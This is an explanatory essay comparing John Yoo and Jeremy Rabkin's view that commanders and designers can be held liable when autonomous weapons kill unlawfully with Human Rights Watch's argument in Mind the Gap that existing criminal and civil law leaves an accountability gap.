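# John Yoo and Jeremy Rabkin on who is responsible when autonomous weapons err

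## Who can be held responsible when a weapon kills unlawfully

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Lawyers and philosophers argue about what should happen if one kills people whom the law protects. The political scientist Horowitz (2016) gives a typical example in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*. A commander sends a robot into a building to clear it of suspected insurgents, and the robot kills the noncombatants inside. The programmer never imagined that situation, and the commander could not reasonably have predicted what the robot did. No person chose those victims, which raises the question of who is responsible for their deaths.

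The question of who is responsible arises only when a killing is unlawful, and much killing in war is lawful. The rules on how armed conflict may be fought, known as the law of war or international humanitarian law, forbid attacks aimed at civilians. They also forbid attacks on military targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack that follows both rules may still kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime.

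Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo, in *Striking Power* (2017), are among the writers who see no special difficulty in deciding who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. When the book came out, Rabkin was a professor of law at George Mason University, and Yoo held a chair in law at Berkeley after serving in the Justice Department under George W. Bush. They argue that robots, cyber weapons and weapons in space let states use force more precisely, which makes war less destructive, and that governments should therefore resist new legal limits on such weapons. They discuss responsibility in one paragraph, where they assign it to commanders and perhaps to programmers and designers. The main opposing text is *Mind the Gap* (2015), by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It concludes that nearly all of these people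 would escape responsibility under existing law. When an autonomous weapon does unlawful harm and no court can hold any person responsible for it, the result is usually called an accountability gap.

### Two definitions of the weapon

Rabkin and Yoo use the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Engaging a target means, in practice, firing at it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it strikes only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. A weapon that selects its own targets while an operator watches and can override it still counts as autonomous, but the department puts it in a supervised subclass.

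Rabkin and Yoo point out that, by this test, autonomous weapons already exist. They name the Phalanx gun on American warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome. Horowitz explains that with guns of the Phalanx type, a person normally identifies the incoming missile or aircraft and fires at it. When too many arrive at once for a person to handle, the operator can switch to an automatic mode, in which the computer targets and fires until someone stops it. Rabkin and Yoo also describe land mines as a primitive form of robotic warfare, although the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that sets American policy in this area, excludes mines. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. This is internal policy, and breaking it is not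 in itself a war crime.

Human Rights Watch writes about a smaller class, which it calls "fully autonomous weapons," that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The class includes robots that operate with no human involvement and robots whose human supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference. A weapon falls outside the class if an operator can effectively review and veto each strike. Human Rights Watch therefore treated Phalanx and Iron Dome as precursors, and wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

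That last statement is out of date. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that went into use in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut its radio link. The same article shows that a weapon's classification depends heavily on how an army chooses to use it. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, but it is semi-autonomous when an operator makes the final call on each strike, as the company's chief executive said was still the case in 2023.

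The US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department's revision that year only dropped the word "human" before "operator". More change may be coming, since *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

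The difference between the two definitions affects the argument about responsibility. Rabkin and Yoo count a Phalanx gun in automatic mode as an autonomous weapon, while Human Rights Watch considers it only a forerunner. The long and fairly uneventful record of such guns is therefore weak evidence against what Human Rights Watch fears. The group's legal conclusions also do not automatically apply to everything the Pentagon calls autonomous.

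### The four legal routes

A person or body can be held to account for an unlawful killing in war through direct criminal responsibility, command responsibility, state responsibility or a civil suit. These routes differ in who is accused, what the accuser must prove and what happens afterwards.

Direct responsibility is criminal liability for committing, ordering or planning a crime oneself, and a conviction usually means prison. International criminal courts generally try only human beings ("natural persons"), so in the case of the building a prosecutor would look to the operator who activated the robot, the commander who ordered its use or, less obviously, the programmer. The prosecutor must prove both a criminal act, such as an attack directed at civilians, and a guilty state of mind, which may be intent, knowledge or recklessness (going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk).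 Which of these is enough depends on the crime and the court. Under the Geneva Conventions and their First Additional Protocol, states must prosecute anyone who wilfully targets civilians or who launches an attack knowing that it will do disproportionate harm, even if the attacker wanted to hit only the military target.

A commander who sent the robot into the building to kill the residents would be directly responsible for their deaths, and Human Rights Watch agrees. The dispute is about a commander who sent it in to fight insurgents.

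For that commander a prosecutor might try command responsibility, the criminal liability of a superior who knew or had reason to know of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Here the superior has given no criminal order, and the offence lies in having done nothing. The tribunal that the UN Security Council set up in 1993 for the former Yugoslavia developed much of the modern doctrine. In its cases the prosecution had to establish the following:

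- A subordinate committed a crime, with every element of it present, including the mental element.
- The superior had effective control over that subordinate, meaning the real ability to prevent or punish what the subordinate did. Rank on paper was not enough.
- The superior knew of the crime, or had reason to know that it was coming or had already happened.
- The superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to punish it.

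The knowledge requirement has two versions, which can give different results. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, the superior must have "had reason to know". The tribunal's judges took this to mean having information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Knowledge of earlier crimes by the same soldiers could be enough, depending on the facts. A commander who had received no warning was not guilty merely for failing to look for one.

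The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, has a stricter rule for military commanders. Its article 28 extends liability to a commander who "should have known" of subordinates' crimes in the circumstances at the time. In 2009, when the court's judges were deciding whether to send the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial, they read the phrase as covering a superior who negligently failed to find out. Article 28 also adds its own requirement that the crimes resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

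Suppose test records show that a robot often mistakes farm tools for rifles, but nobody sent the records to the commander, and the commander never asked for them. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, the commander had no notice of the danger. Under article 28, a prosecutor could argue that a competent commander would have asked for the records. Human Rights Watch uses "should have known" in its summary and "reason to know" in its legal analysis, but it works through the consequences of only the second phrase.

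The standard that applies depends on where the trial takes place. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, but the court claims the power to try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. National courts can also try war crimes. A convicted commander faces prison, as does a person convicted of direct responsibility.

State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for its unlawful acts, including those of its armed forces. To succeed against the state that used the weapon, the claimant, usually another state, must show that the act was that state's and that it broke an international obligation. It does not have to show that any individual had a guilty mind. The state then owes reparation, such as compensation or a guarantee that the act will not happen again, but no person is punished.

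Victims or their families can bring a civil suit without waiting for a prosecutor or a government to act. They can sue the government whose forces used the weapon, claiming that those forces were negligent or reckless. They might argue that the weapon was prone to unlawful attacks, or that the forces sent it somewhere it was likely to kill civilians. Before they can try to prove this, they have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state in court unless the state consents or an exception applies.

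The family can also sue the manufacturer, which Human Rights Watch takes to include the firms that wrote the software. The usual basis is product liability, under which the family must prove that the weapon was defective and that the defect caused the death. Human Rights Watch concentrates on American law because plaintiffs tend to do well under it. That law recognizes two main kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, like a steering wheel that seizes up, and the family need not show that anyone was at fault. A design defect is a foreseeable and unreasonable risk in the design itself that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. The family does not have to prove that anyone intended harm in either case. If the suit succeeds, the defendant pays damages, but nobody goes to prison, and the verdict carries less public condemnation than a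 criminal conviction.

### Where the idea of a gap came from

The idea that nobody might be to blame for a machine's harmful act began in moral philosophy. In a 2004 article, Andreas Matthias described what he called the responsibility gap. He argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and operator cannot predict its behaviour well enough to be morally responsible for everything it does. His argument covered learning machines in general and did not focus on war.

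Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He asked who could be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed what would be a war crime. According to Schieman, who later wrote about the same gap, Sparrow found that nobody could justly hold the engineers, the commander or the machine responsible. Sparrow then added a premise from the ethics of war, that fighting is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for unjustified killing. If both steps hold, using autonomous weapons is wrong however accurately they shoot. Because Sparrow's claim was about justice, the moral gap need not be a legal one, and a legal system might still convict a commander he would think blameless.

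The campaign for a ban took up the objection from 2012. In November of that year, two days before the date on the Pentagon's directive, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them, mainly because such weapons seemed incapable of complying with the law of war. A coalition of organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then took the demand to governments, and *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) still described the coalition as leading the movement for a pre-emptive ban. By 2016, when more than a hundred countries and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for a week of talks on these weapons, Horowitz listed the accountability gap among the opponents' key arguments.

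*Mind the Gap* had turned the philosophers' claim into a legal one, with a chapter on criminal liability and another on civil suits. In 2017, Rabkin and Yoo restated the objection as two claims: that without an individual at the trigger, international law would have "no one to hold accountable" for crimes, and that the threat of a trial would not deter a robot.

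## Yoo and Rabkin's answer: commanders and designers can already be held responsible

Rabkin and Yoo answer the objection in a six-sentence paragraph in chapter 5 of *Striking Power*. They begin by saying that the critics "mistake distance for independence". They seem to mean that autonomous weapons continue an old trend in which soldiers do harm from further and further away. A gunner is still responsible for a shell that lands ten miles away. In an essay adapted from the book, *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* (2017), they compare remotely piloted drones to long-range artillery, aerial bombing and ballistic missiles.

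A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may not only be far from the target but also not know when the weapon will fire or at whom. But Yoo and Rabkin point out that even a weapon that picks its own targets "still must receive a command to deploy", and a court can try the person who gives that command.

Rabkin and Yoo next say only that it "does not seem unreasonable" to hold a commander responsible for a robot's foreseeable actions. The word "foreseeable" limits the claim a good deal. In the earlier example, a robot kills residents while clearing a building of insurgents. The deaths were foreseeable if the commander knew that the robot fired at anyone carrying a long object, but not if sound test results had shown that it could tell a broom from a rifle. Rabkin and Yoo do not say who would be responsible in the second case.

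Yoo and Rabkin also leave open whether the commander must actually have seen the danger, or if it is enough that a careful officer would have noticed it. Negligence of this kind can be enough for command responsibility under the Rome Statute, but direct responsibility usually requires more.

Rabkin and Yoo then compare robots with human troops. Commanders "already bear 'command responsibility' for some war crimes committed by their troops", and they could bear "an even closer responsibility" for robots, because robots would have less discretion to break the law. Rabkin and Yoo do not spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to supply. A soldier can disobey orders, loot a house or take revenge for a dead friend, and a superior who did everything possible to prevent this is not guilty of it. A robot has no such motives, so if it kills the wrong people, the cause lies in choices people made about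 its design, its orders or where to send it.

This is persuasive for the weapons that Rabkin and Yoo describe in the same chapter: mines, automated sentries, a cruise missile with software to choose among targets once it reaches an area, and a drone with preset responses to certain "target profiles". Some of their other claims about autonomous weapons make it less persuasive. They expect states to want autonomy most where an enemy can cut the radio link, and there a commander may have no chance to prevent a crime after launch. They also write that the choice to kill will result from work on the weapon "by a number of participants, both military and civilian". Critics see this as the problem, since each participant may have done or known too little to be guilty of anything. Rabkin and Yoo treat the same people as possible defendants, suggesting that liability "could even extend to the programmers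 or designers of robotic weapons".

Rabkin and Yoo word most of this argument tentatively, using "not unreasonable", "could" and "could even". Apart from the opening charge against the critics, only two of the six sentences are unqualified. In these, they state that someone must order the weapon into action and that commanders answer for some crimes of their troops. The second is the only statement about existing law, and it concerns human soldiers. Rabkin and Yoo therefore claim that it would be sensible if a court could convict a commander for what a robot did, and that the law already contains something similar, but they do not show that a court could do so today.

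### The works they cite

Two footnotes support the paragraph. The first, on commanders, cites two 2016 works by the law professors Jens David Ohlin and Peter Margulies for "a recent argument in this direction". It introduces them with "see generally", which in American legal writing usually marks background reading rather than direct authority.

In "The Combatant's Stance", Ohlin thinks that soldiers who face a sophisticated autonomous weapon can work out what it will do next only by treating it as they would a human enemy, as something with beliefs and aims. In his view, the weapon's commander can still be guilty of committing a war crime through the machine, whatever the machine's own moral status. His precedents come from Nuremberg and later tribunals, which dealt with defendants who had allowed a metaphorical machine, such as a concentration camp, to commit crimes. He argues that the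 law must now move from the metaphorical machine to a literal one.

Ohlin's theory is one of direct responsibility, in which the crime is the commander's own. It suits Rabkin and Yoo's argument better than the comparison with troops does. That comparison relies on command responsibility, which requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a robot may be incapable of committing one. Ohlin presents his theory partly as existing law, because he thinks the tribunals laid down the basic framework, and partly as a development still to come.

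But the precedent fits some commanders better than others. People who ran a concentration camp knew what it was for, whereas the commander in the example sent the robot to fight insurgents and wanted nobody else to die. Ohlin himself expects many cases to depend on recklessness, and he says international criminal law has struggled to develop a coherent theory of reckless crimes or a practical way to prosecute them. Rabkin and Yoo do not mention this problem, although it concerns the cases they have in mind, because a commander who could foresee a wrongful killing but did not want it will often have been reckless at most.

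Margulies stays with command responsibility and proposes a standard he calls dynamic diligence, under which commanders would have to keep reviewing how a weapon behaves and adjusting how people supervise it. This is mainly a proposal about what the law should demand. It would somewhat clarify the word "foreseeable", because a commander who must keep checking will learn of more dangers and have fewer excuses for missing them. The standard would be hard to apply, though, to a weapon that an army has sent beyond radio range, where Rabkin and Yoo expect such weapons to be most useful.

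The second footnote, on programmers and designers, cites a single page of *Conflict Law* (2014) by William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, without quoting it or explaining what it adds. There is some reason to hold programmers and designers responsible, since whoever writes the targeting software decides in advance what the weapon will treat as an enemy, a decision that a soldier makes when using a rifle. But the argument about commanders does not carry over to programmers, who give no order to deploy, command nobody in the field, and may have finished their work years before the war began.

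Rabkin and Yoo also do not say whether "liability" here means prison or damages. If they mean prison, two earlier works disagree with them. Human Rights Watch thought criminal punishment would be unreasonable in most cases, because the programmer might not intend or even foresee the robot's wrongful acts. *War Torts* (2016), a law review article on accountability for autonomous weapons, finds that programmers, designers and commanders are directly responsible only if they wilfully contributed to the crime.

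### The argument from fewer mistakes

Rabkin and Yoo put more weight on a different argument, made directly after the paragraph on liability. They imagine someone arguing from reciprocity that if we want only human beings to decide whether to kill us, we should follow the same rule towards others. They doubt that people would want this most, because they think someone who is going to be killed in war has a greater interest in being killed on legitimate grounds than in having a human make the final decision. They conclude that the law should prefer whatever method does least harm to civilians over any minimum of human participation. If an army can program a robot to make fewer errors and do less collateral damage than a human fighter, they write, "we should choose the robot".

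Suppose, for example, that human soldiers clearing a hundred buildings would wrongly kill twenty residents, and that robots would wrongly kill five. Banning the robots so that there is always someone to put on trial would then mean fifteen more wrongful deaths. Anyone who still wants the ban has to say that accountability is worth those deaths, or deny that robots will ever do so well. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premise, that fighting is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for unjustified killing, has to give the first reply.

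Even so, the argument leaves open who is responsible for the five. It gives a reason to tolerate an accountability gap if there is one, but doesn't show that there is none. Liability also still has a purpose when the error rate is low, because the prospect of a trial or a lawsuit might help push commanders and manufacturers to keep it low.

In their essay, Rabkin and Yoo offer thin evidence that autonomous weapons would make fewer errors. They report an estimate that American drone strikes in Pakistan killed 2,789 members of the Taliban, al-Qaeda and their allies between 2006 and 2015, along with 158 civilians, or about one civilian for every eighteen fighters. But human operators fired those missiles by remote command. The figures may reflect good surveillance and accurate missiles, but they aren't evidence of how a weapon that chooses its own targets would perform.

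Their other comparison is with Google's self-driving system, which had by then covered more than half a million miles without an accident, while American drivers covered about 3 trillion miles a year and 32,000 people died. That is about one death for every 94 million miles. Half a million miles is much too short a record to show whether the car is less deadly than a human driver, and nobody on the road was trying to deceive it.

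Antonio Perez, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, complains more generally in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots* (2019), a long review of the book, that Yoo and Rabkin seem to treat theoretical possibilities "as morally certain outcomes". This is a little unfair to the passage about choosing the robot, which starts with an "if", and to the essay, where governments are asked to weigh gains in accuracy against "any risk that robots will run amok". It is a fairer criticism of the book's general optimism.

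Perez prefers the approach of Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. Scharre wants to pair people with machines. The human would operate the weapon, make the moral judgment of whether military necessity outweighs the likely harm to civilians, and act as a fail-safe if circumstances change. This would also make it much easier to assign responsibility, at least where the human has time to judge, because a person would have decided on the strike, but it does not help with weapons that operate out of contact.

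### A smaller class of unlawful harm

Neither Perez nor the book's other early reviewer, the New York lawyer Vincent Vitkowsky, discusses command responsibility. Vitkowsky was more struck by Yoo and Rabkin's proposed changes to the rules on targeting. These changes matter for responsibility too, because nobody has to answer for an attack that the law permits.

Rabkin and Yoo accept that armies must not aim at civilians, but they find the rule "less compelling" when it protects civilian property and infrastructure. They would let a state attack a power plant, a runway or a financial centre to put pressure on an enemy government. They would even prefer this to attacking a military base if it needed less force and risked less death and destruction. Vitkowsky (2017), in *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, calls this "probably the book's most radical, revisionist legal claim". Yoo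 kept to this position after the book was published. In November 2017, KQED announced a radio interview with him, *UC Law Professor John Yoo on Changing the Rules of War*. The announcement gives whether armies may target civilian infrastructure as his example of where the law needs to change.

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a power station that serves only a city's homes and hospitals. Under present law, that is an attack on a civilian object, and an officer who knowingly ordered it could face prosecution. Under the rule Rabkin and Yoo propose, the attack would be lawful if it was less destructive than bombing a barracks, so no court would decide who was responsible.

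Vitkowsky, who otherwise thinks the book "fine and serious", doubts that the harm would be as slight as Yoo and Rabkin expect. In a power cut, traffic lights fail and cars crash, ambulances arrive late, and patients on machines die. While he was writing, hospitals in Texas were moving infants out of intensive care ahead of Hurricane Harvey, for fear that their respirators would lose power. Under the new rule, a prosecutor would have to argue over whether the officer should have expected those deaths, whereas today the choice of target could be enough.

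Rabkin and Yoo would also replace the test of proportionality, which compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. They would ask instead whether the harm from an attack "significantly outweighs" its benefits in ending the war sooner and with less destruction, and they count pressure on enemy leaders among those benefits. To convict a commander of a disproportionate robot attack, a prosecutor would then have to show that the attack was plainly a bad way to shorten the war. Courts are poorly equipped to judge that, and commanders could nearly always offer some defence.

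Yoo and Rabkin oppose the present proportionality test partly because they think nobody can apply it. They call it "unworkable" to ask commanders to put a value on an enemy civilian's life, and they cite the Pentagon's concession, in its law of war manual, that the answer "may be subjective and imprecise". If they are right, commanders are already hard to convict of disproportionate attacks, with or without robots. That is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same chapter, that commanders can be held responsible for what their robots do.

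There is also a tension in how Rabkin and Yoo treat old law. Perez compares their method to that of German lawyers in the First World War, who held that rules written for surface cruisers did not bind submarines. British lawyers replied that the duty to save passengers and crew before sinking a merchant ship applied to every vessel. On targeting, Rabkin and Yoo are close to the Germans, arguing that new weapons have made old restrictions obsolete. On responsibility, they take the British side and assume that a doctrine made for human troops can be extended to machines. They could defend this combination by saying they keep whichever rules make war less destructive. But they would then need to give a reason to think that command responsibility works for robots, and they offer only the comparison with troops.

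### Who would try the commander, and who would pay

Rabkin and Yoo name no court in their answer. An international court seems an unlikely choice for them, since Perez finds in the book an "intense animus" towards international law, or at least towards readings of it that would restrain new weapons. Their notes to chapter 5 do mention one review by an international prosecutor. Critics of NATO's 1999 air war against Serbia had said that pilots should have flown lower to check by eye whether their targets were military. In 2000 the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected the complaint.

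That leaves national courts, especially those of the commander's own country. An American court-martial can try an American officer without the help of any international body. But a trial will happen only if the government is willing to prosecute an officer for using a weapon it bought, tested and approved. The officer's lawyers would surely emphasize that approval.

Enemy courts do sometimes try commanders. In the best-known case of command responsibility, an American military commission in 1945 sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death over atrocities by troops under his command in the Philippines. But Yamashita had lost the war, while Rabkin and Yoo mostly write about powerful states that fight at a distance and expect to win. The officers of such states rarely fall into enemy hands.

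Yoo and Rabkin are more interested in what states can do to one another. In chapter 5 they defend an older view of war that allowed more retaliation, and they suggest that retaliatory strikes need not be limited to military objectives. Retaliation may discourage a government from breaking the law again, but it does not punish the officer who sent the robot, and it may harm people who had nothing to do with the crime.

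Surprisingly, the chapter contains no argument from state responsibility. Such an argument would avoid the need to prove what a commander knew, which is the hardest problem in the criminal cases. *War Torts* had made one the year before. It opens with the example of a torpedo-armed naval weapon that patrols a set area, attacks whatever it identifies as an enemy warship, and one day sinks a cruise ship. The article argues that a ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely to succeed and that states should instead be strictly liable, owing compensation for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault.

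Writers who want to keep the weapons and deny that there is an accountability gap could well have adopted this proposal. Perhaps it did not appeal to Rabkin and Yoo because it would make each mistake expensive for the state that used the weapon, and they value robots partly for making force cheaper for Western states to use. It would also leave the question of criminal responsibility unchanged.

Yoo and Rabkin's answer may be so short because of the critics they chose to address. The critic they quote on this point, Peter Asaro, argues that it is morally wrong to design systems which "lack responsible and accountable agents". They cite only *Losing Humanity* from Human Rights Watch, and not *Mind the Gap*, which had been out for two years. *Mind the Gap* examined the doctrine that Yoo and Rabkin rely on and concluded that a commander would "still escape liability in most cases".

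## Human Rights Watch's answer: existing law would leave no one responsible

Human Rights Watch accepts in *Mind the Gap* that it would be fairly easy to hold a state responsible for what its autonomous weapons do. *Mind the Gap* is about personal accountability, which means holding a particular person or company responsible. Human Rights Watch wants this partly to deter people, who may think twice if they know they could face trial. It also wants retribution, because a conviction gives victims public recognition that someone wronged them. Naming the guilty person also spares others on the same side from collective blame, which can lead to revenge. Compensation helps, but Human Rights Watch does not accept it as a substitute.

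The group also relies on the duty to prosecute war crimes, and on human rights treaties that require states to give victims an effective remedy. The duty to prosecute gives its argument less support than it seems to, because it applies only to war crimes. If nobody had a guilty mind, a state that prosecutes nobody may not have broken it. *War Torts* goes further, arguing that without wilful human action no one can "or should" be criminally liable.

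### Why direct responsibility fails

When a soldier shoots a civilian, a court can try the soldier. Human Rights Watch argues that when a fully autonomous weapon does so, there is nobody to try in the soldier's place. The weapon has no intentions, international courts try only human beings, and punishment would mean nothing to a machine.

Human Rights Watch thinks a court could convict the commander who sent the robot into the building only if the commander intended a crime. It thinks this is true whether the law treats the robot as a soldier under command or as an ordinary weapon, because the commander did not foresee the deaths.

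This is roughly the rule at the International Criminal Court. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and that in the Katanga case the court declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it. Elsewhere, as *War Torts* notes, recklessness can be enough for some war crimes. A commander who had watched the robot fire in tests at people carrying brooms, and sent it in anyway, might therefore be guilty in a national court. Human Rights Watch's argument holds for a commander who had no such warning.

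Even a deliberate crime could be hard to prove, because the operator and the programmers all give the robot something like orders, and each could blame the others.

### Four obstacles to command responsibility

Command responsibility seems the natural alternative, because a robot that chooses its own targets resembles a soldier under command. Human Rights Watch accepts the comparison but argues that the doctrine fails at four points.

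Human Rights Watch begins with the rule that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A robot can do the forbidden act, such as shooting someone who is surrendering, but it has no guilty mind, so the act is not a crime and the commander has none to answer for. Human Rights Watch concludes that command responsibility would never apply to these weapons.

This is the broadest of the four objections, because it applies no matter how well the weapon works. But it depends on treating the robot as the subordinate. If the robot is legally just a weapon, the subordinates are the soldiers who operate it, and their commander may have to answer for crimes they commit with it. That helps a prosecutor only if one of those soldiers had a guilty mind.

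A commander's liability also depends on what the commander knew or had reason to know. A commander would know of an unlawful attack in advance only if the weapon reported its target before firing, and a weapon whose strikes an operator could then veto would fall outside Human Rights Watch's definition. A prosecutor would therefore usually have to argue that earlier incidents had put the commander on notice. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's shooting of a civilian would be a warning about that robot only or about every robot with the same program. It also asks whether a robot's mistaking a farmer for a fighter would warn the commander that it may also misjudge how many bystanders an attack will kill, and whether it matters how well the commander understands software.

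Human Rights Watch leaves these questions open and expects the uncertainty to help defendants. The first question seems easier to answer for robots than for people. One soldier's crime is weak evidence of what another soldier will do, but robots with the same software and sensors will tend to make the same mistakes, so a known failure in one is a good reason to check the rest.

The last two obstacles overlap. Nobody can punish a robot, so the commander's only remaining duty is to prevent its crimes. But the robot may act too fast for anyone to stop it, or may keep fighting after it loses radio contact. For the same reasons, the commander may lack effective control. Human Rights Watch also expects judges who know little about robotics to hesitate to reject a commander's claim that nobody could have predicted what the machine did.

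But a commander can always decide not to launch the weapon. Human Rights Watch concedes this in a footnote and replies that holding the weapon back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. That is true, but it makes the last two obstacles depend heavily on the second. If a crime was foreseeable, the commander could have prevented it by leaving the robot behind, and Rabkin and Yoo would hold commanders responsible only for foreseeable acts.

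Human Rights Watch's argument is strongest for the time before commanders have any warning. If a soldier murders a civilian and the commander had no reason to expect it, only the soldier is liable, so if a robot does the same, no one is. The robot could kill unlawfully several times before anyone had a duty to stop it, during what Human Rights Watch calls an "accountability-free period". Hundreds of copies sent out beyond radio range might do a great deal of harm before the first report came in. The period ends once commanders are on notice. Human Rights Watch says they must then take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent more such attacks. They could be liable for doing nothing, at least if a court had found a way past the first obstacle.

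### Programmers and designers

Rabkin and Yoo suggested that programmers and designers might also be liable. Human Rights Watch applies the same analysis to programmers and designers as to commanders, and adds that they may understand even less than commanders about the circumstances in which the robot will fight.

Timing creates a further problem, which *Mind the Gap* does not discuss. A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be connected with it, but a programmer may finish the targeting software years before the war starts. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) complains that the rules on military force neglect peacetime preparation, even though developers build legal interpretations and value judgments into the software at that stage.

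*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* points out that international criminal law covers people who facilitate a crime as well as those who carry it out. Help can come before the crime, so a programmer who worked in peacetime could still be an accomplice to a killing in wartime. But there must be a crime to assist, and there is none if the commander is innocent and the robot cannot commit a crime. The programmer must also have known that the work would help someone commit a crime, and the Rome Statute requires that this was its purpose. These rules might cover someone who adapted a drone to help a government massacre civilians, but they would not cover someone who was merely careless.

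A harder case is a programmer who, without the commander's knowledge, writes the software to kill civilians. The Rome Statute allows a conviction for committing a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. The defence would argue that the programmer acted in peacetime, and the prosecution would argue that the crime took place when the weapon fired. It is not clear who would win. A programmer who did the same thing in an update during the war could not use this defence.

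Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, discuss adapting command responsibility and accessory liability to such crimes. Doing so would change the law that Human Rights Watch examined. Without a change of this kind, a careless programmer probably could not be held responsible under that law.

### Civil suits

Human Rights Watch thinks a civil suit would rarely succeed where a prosecution would fail, even in the United States, although civil courts can hold people liable for carelessness. A victim's family may live on another continent and have no money for lawyers and technical experts, and the government may say the technology is a state secret.

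A family suing the US government also has to overcome sovereign immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives that immunity for many claims, but it has three exceptions that matter here:

- The discretionary function exception covers policy decisions, which would probably include the choice to use an autonomous weapon in a particular place.
- The combatant activities exception covers what the armed forces do in wartime combat, and courts have applied it to undeclared conflicts too.
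- The foreign country exception covers claims that arise abroad, even if officials planned the operation in the United States.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner. Relatives of the passengers sued the US government and the manufacturers of the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled against them on both claims, because the shooting was a combatant activity.

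Manufacturers have a second protection, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
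2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

Human Rights Watch expects armies to be closely involved in designing autonomous weapons, so most manufacturers would pass this test. It makes an exception for weapons that an army buys off the shelf or approves without real scrutiny.

The U.S. Supreme Court recently narrowed contractors' protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, severely injuring an American soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber, but a federal appeals court held that Hencely could not sue because the case arose from combat operations. The Supreme Court overturned that decision by six votes to three. It rejected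 blanket immunity for contractors in a war zone and reasoned that a contractor needs protection only when the suit really challenges a military decision. It also noted that the *Boyle* test generally does not protect contractors when the product is a stock model or when the government's specifications did not mention the feature that caused the harm.

If the Army specifies a drone's range and payload but leaves the targeting software to the manufacturer, then after *Hencely* the manufacturer might have to defend that software in court. It would also find it harder to attribute the fatal shot to the military than the manufacturers in *Koohi* did, because no crew member chose the target. But *Hencely* was not about a weapon, and the plaintiff was an American soldier, so a foreign family could still lose. Still, the ruling makes Human Rights Watch's prediction about contractors look too confident.

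A family that overcame these immunities would still have to prove a defect. Courts often infer a manufacturing defect from the failure itself, since brakes that work as designed do not fail. They cannot easily infer one when a robot kills a civilian, because the law of war permits some civilian deaths and the robot may have worked as designed.

To decide whether a design is defective, some courts ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Other courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer design was available. Human Rights Watch expects the manufacturer to say that the robot protects soldiers, that there is little to compare it with, and that everyone knows weapons are dangerous.

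The argument that there was nothing to compare was stronger in 2015 than it is now. A family could point to drones like the Altius, which can leave the final decision to an operator. The manufacturer would presumably reply that a drone that waits for approval is useless once the enemy jams its radio link.

A more basic reply to the civil half of *Mind the Gap* is that these immunities have little to do with autonomy. The *Vincennes* had a crew, and the helicopter in *Boyle* had a pilot. The immunities also block suits over crewed weapons, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not change that. Autonomy accounts for only some of the difficulty of proving a defect. Human Rights Watch could answer that when a crew fires unlawfully, a prosecutor can at least try the crew, so the victim's family does not depend on a civil suit. But then the civil argument adds to the case against autonomous weapons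 only if the criminal argument is right.

### No-fault compensation and the case for a ban

Human Rights Watch considers one way around these problems, a compensation scheme like the American one for people injured by vaccines. The family would apply to the government that used the weapon and would have to prove only the harm, not a defect or anyone's negligence. The group doubts that many governments would agree to this, or that the weapons are valuable enough to society to justify it. It objects mainly that the scheme would assign no blame and do little to deter. Armies already make voluntary payments to civilian victims while denying legal fault.

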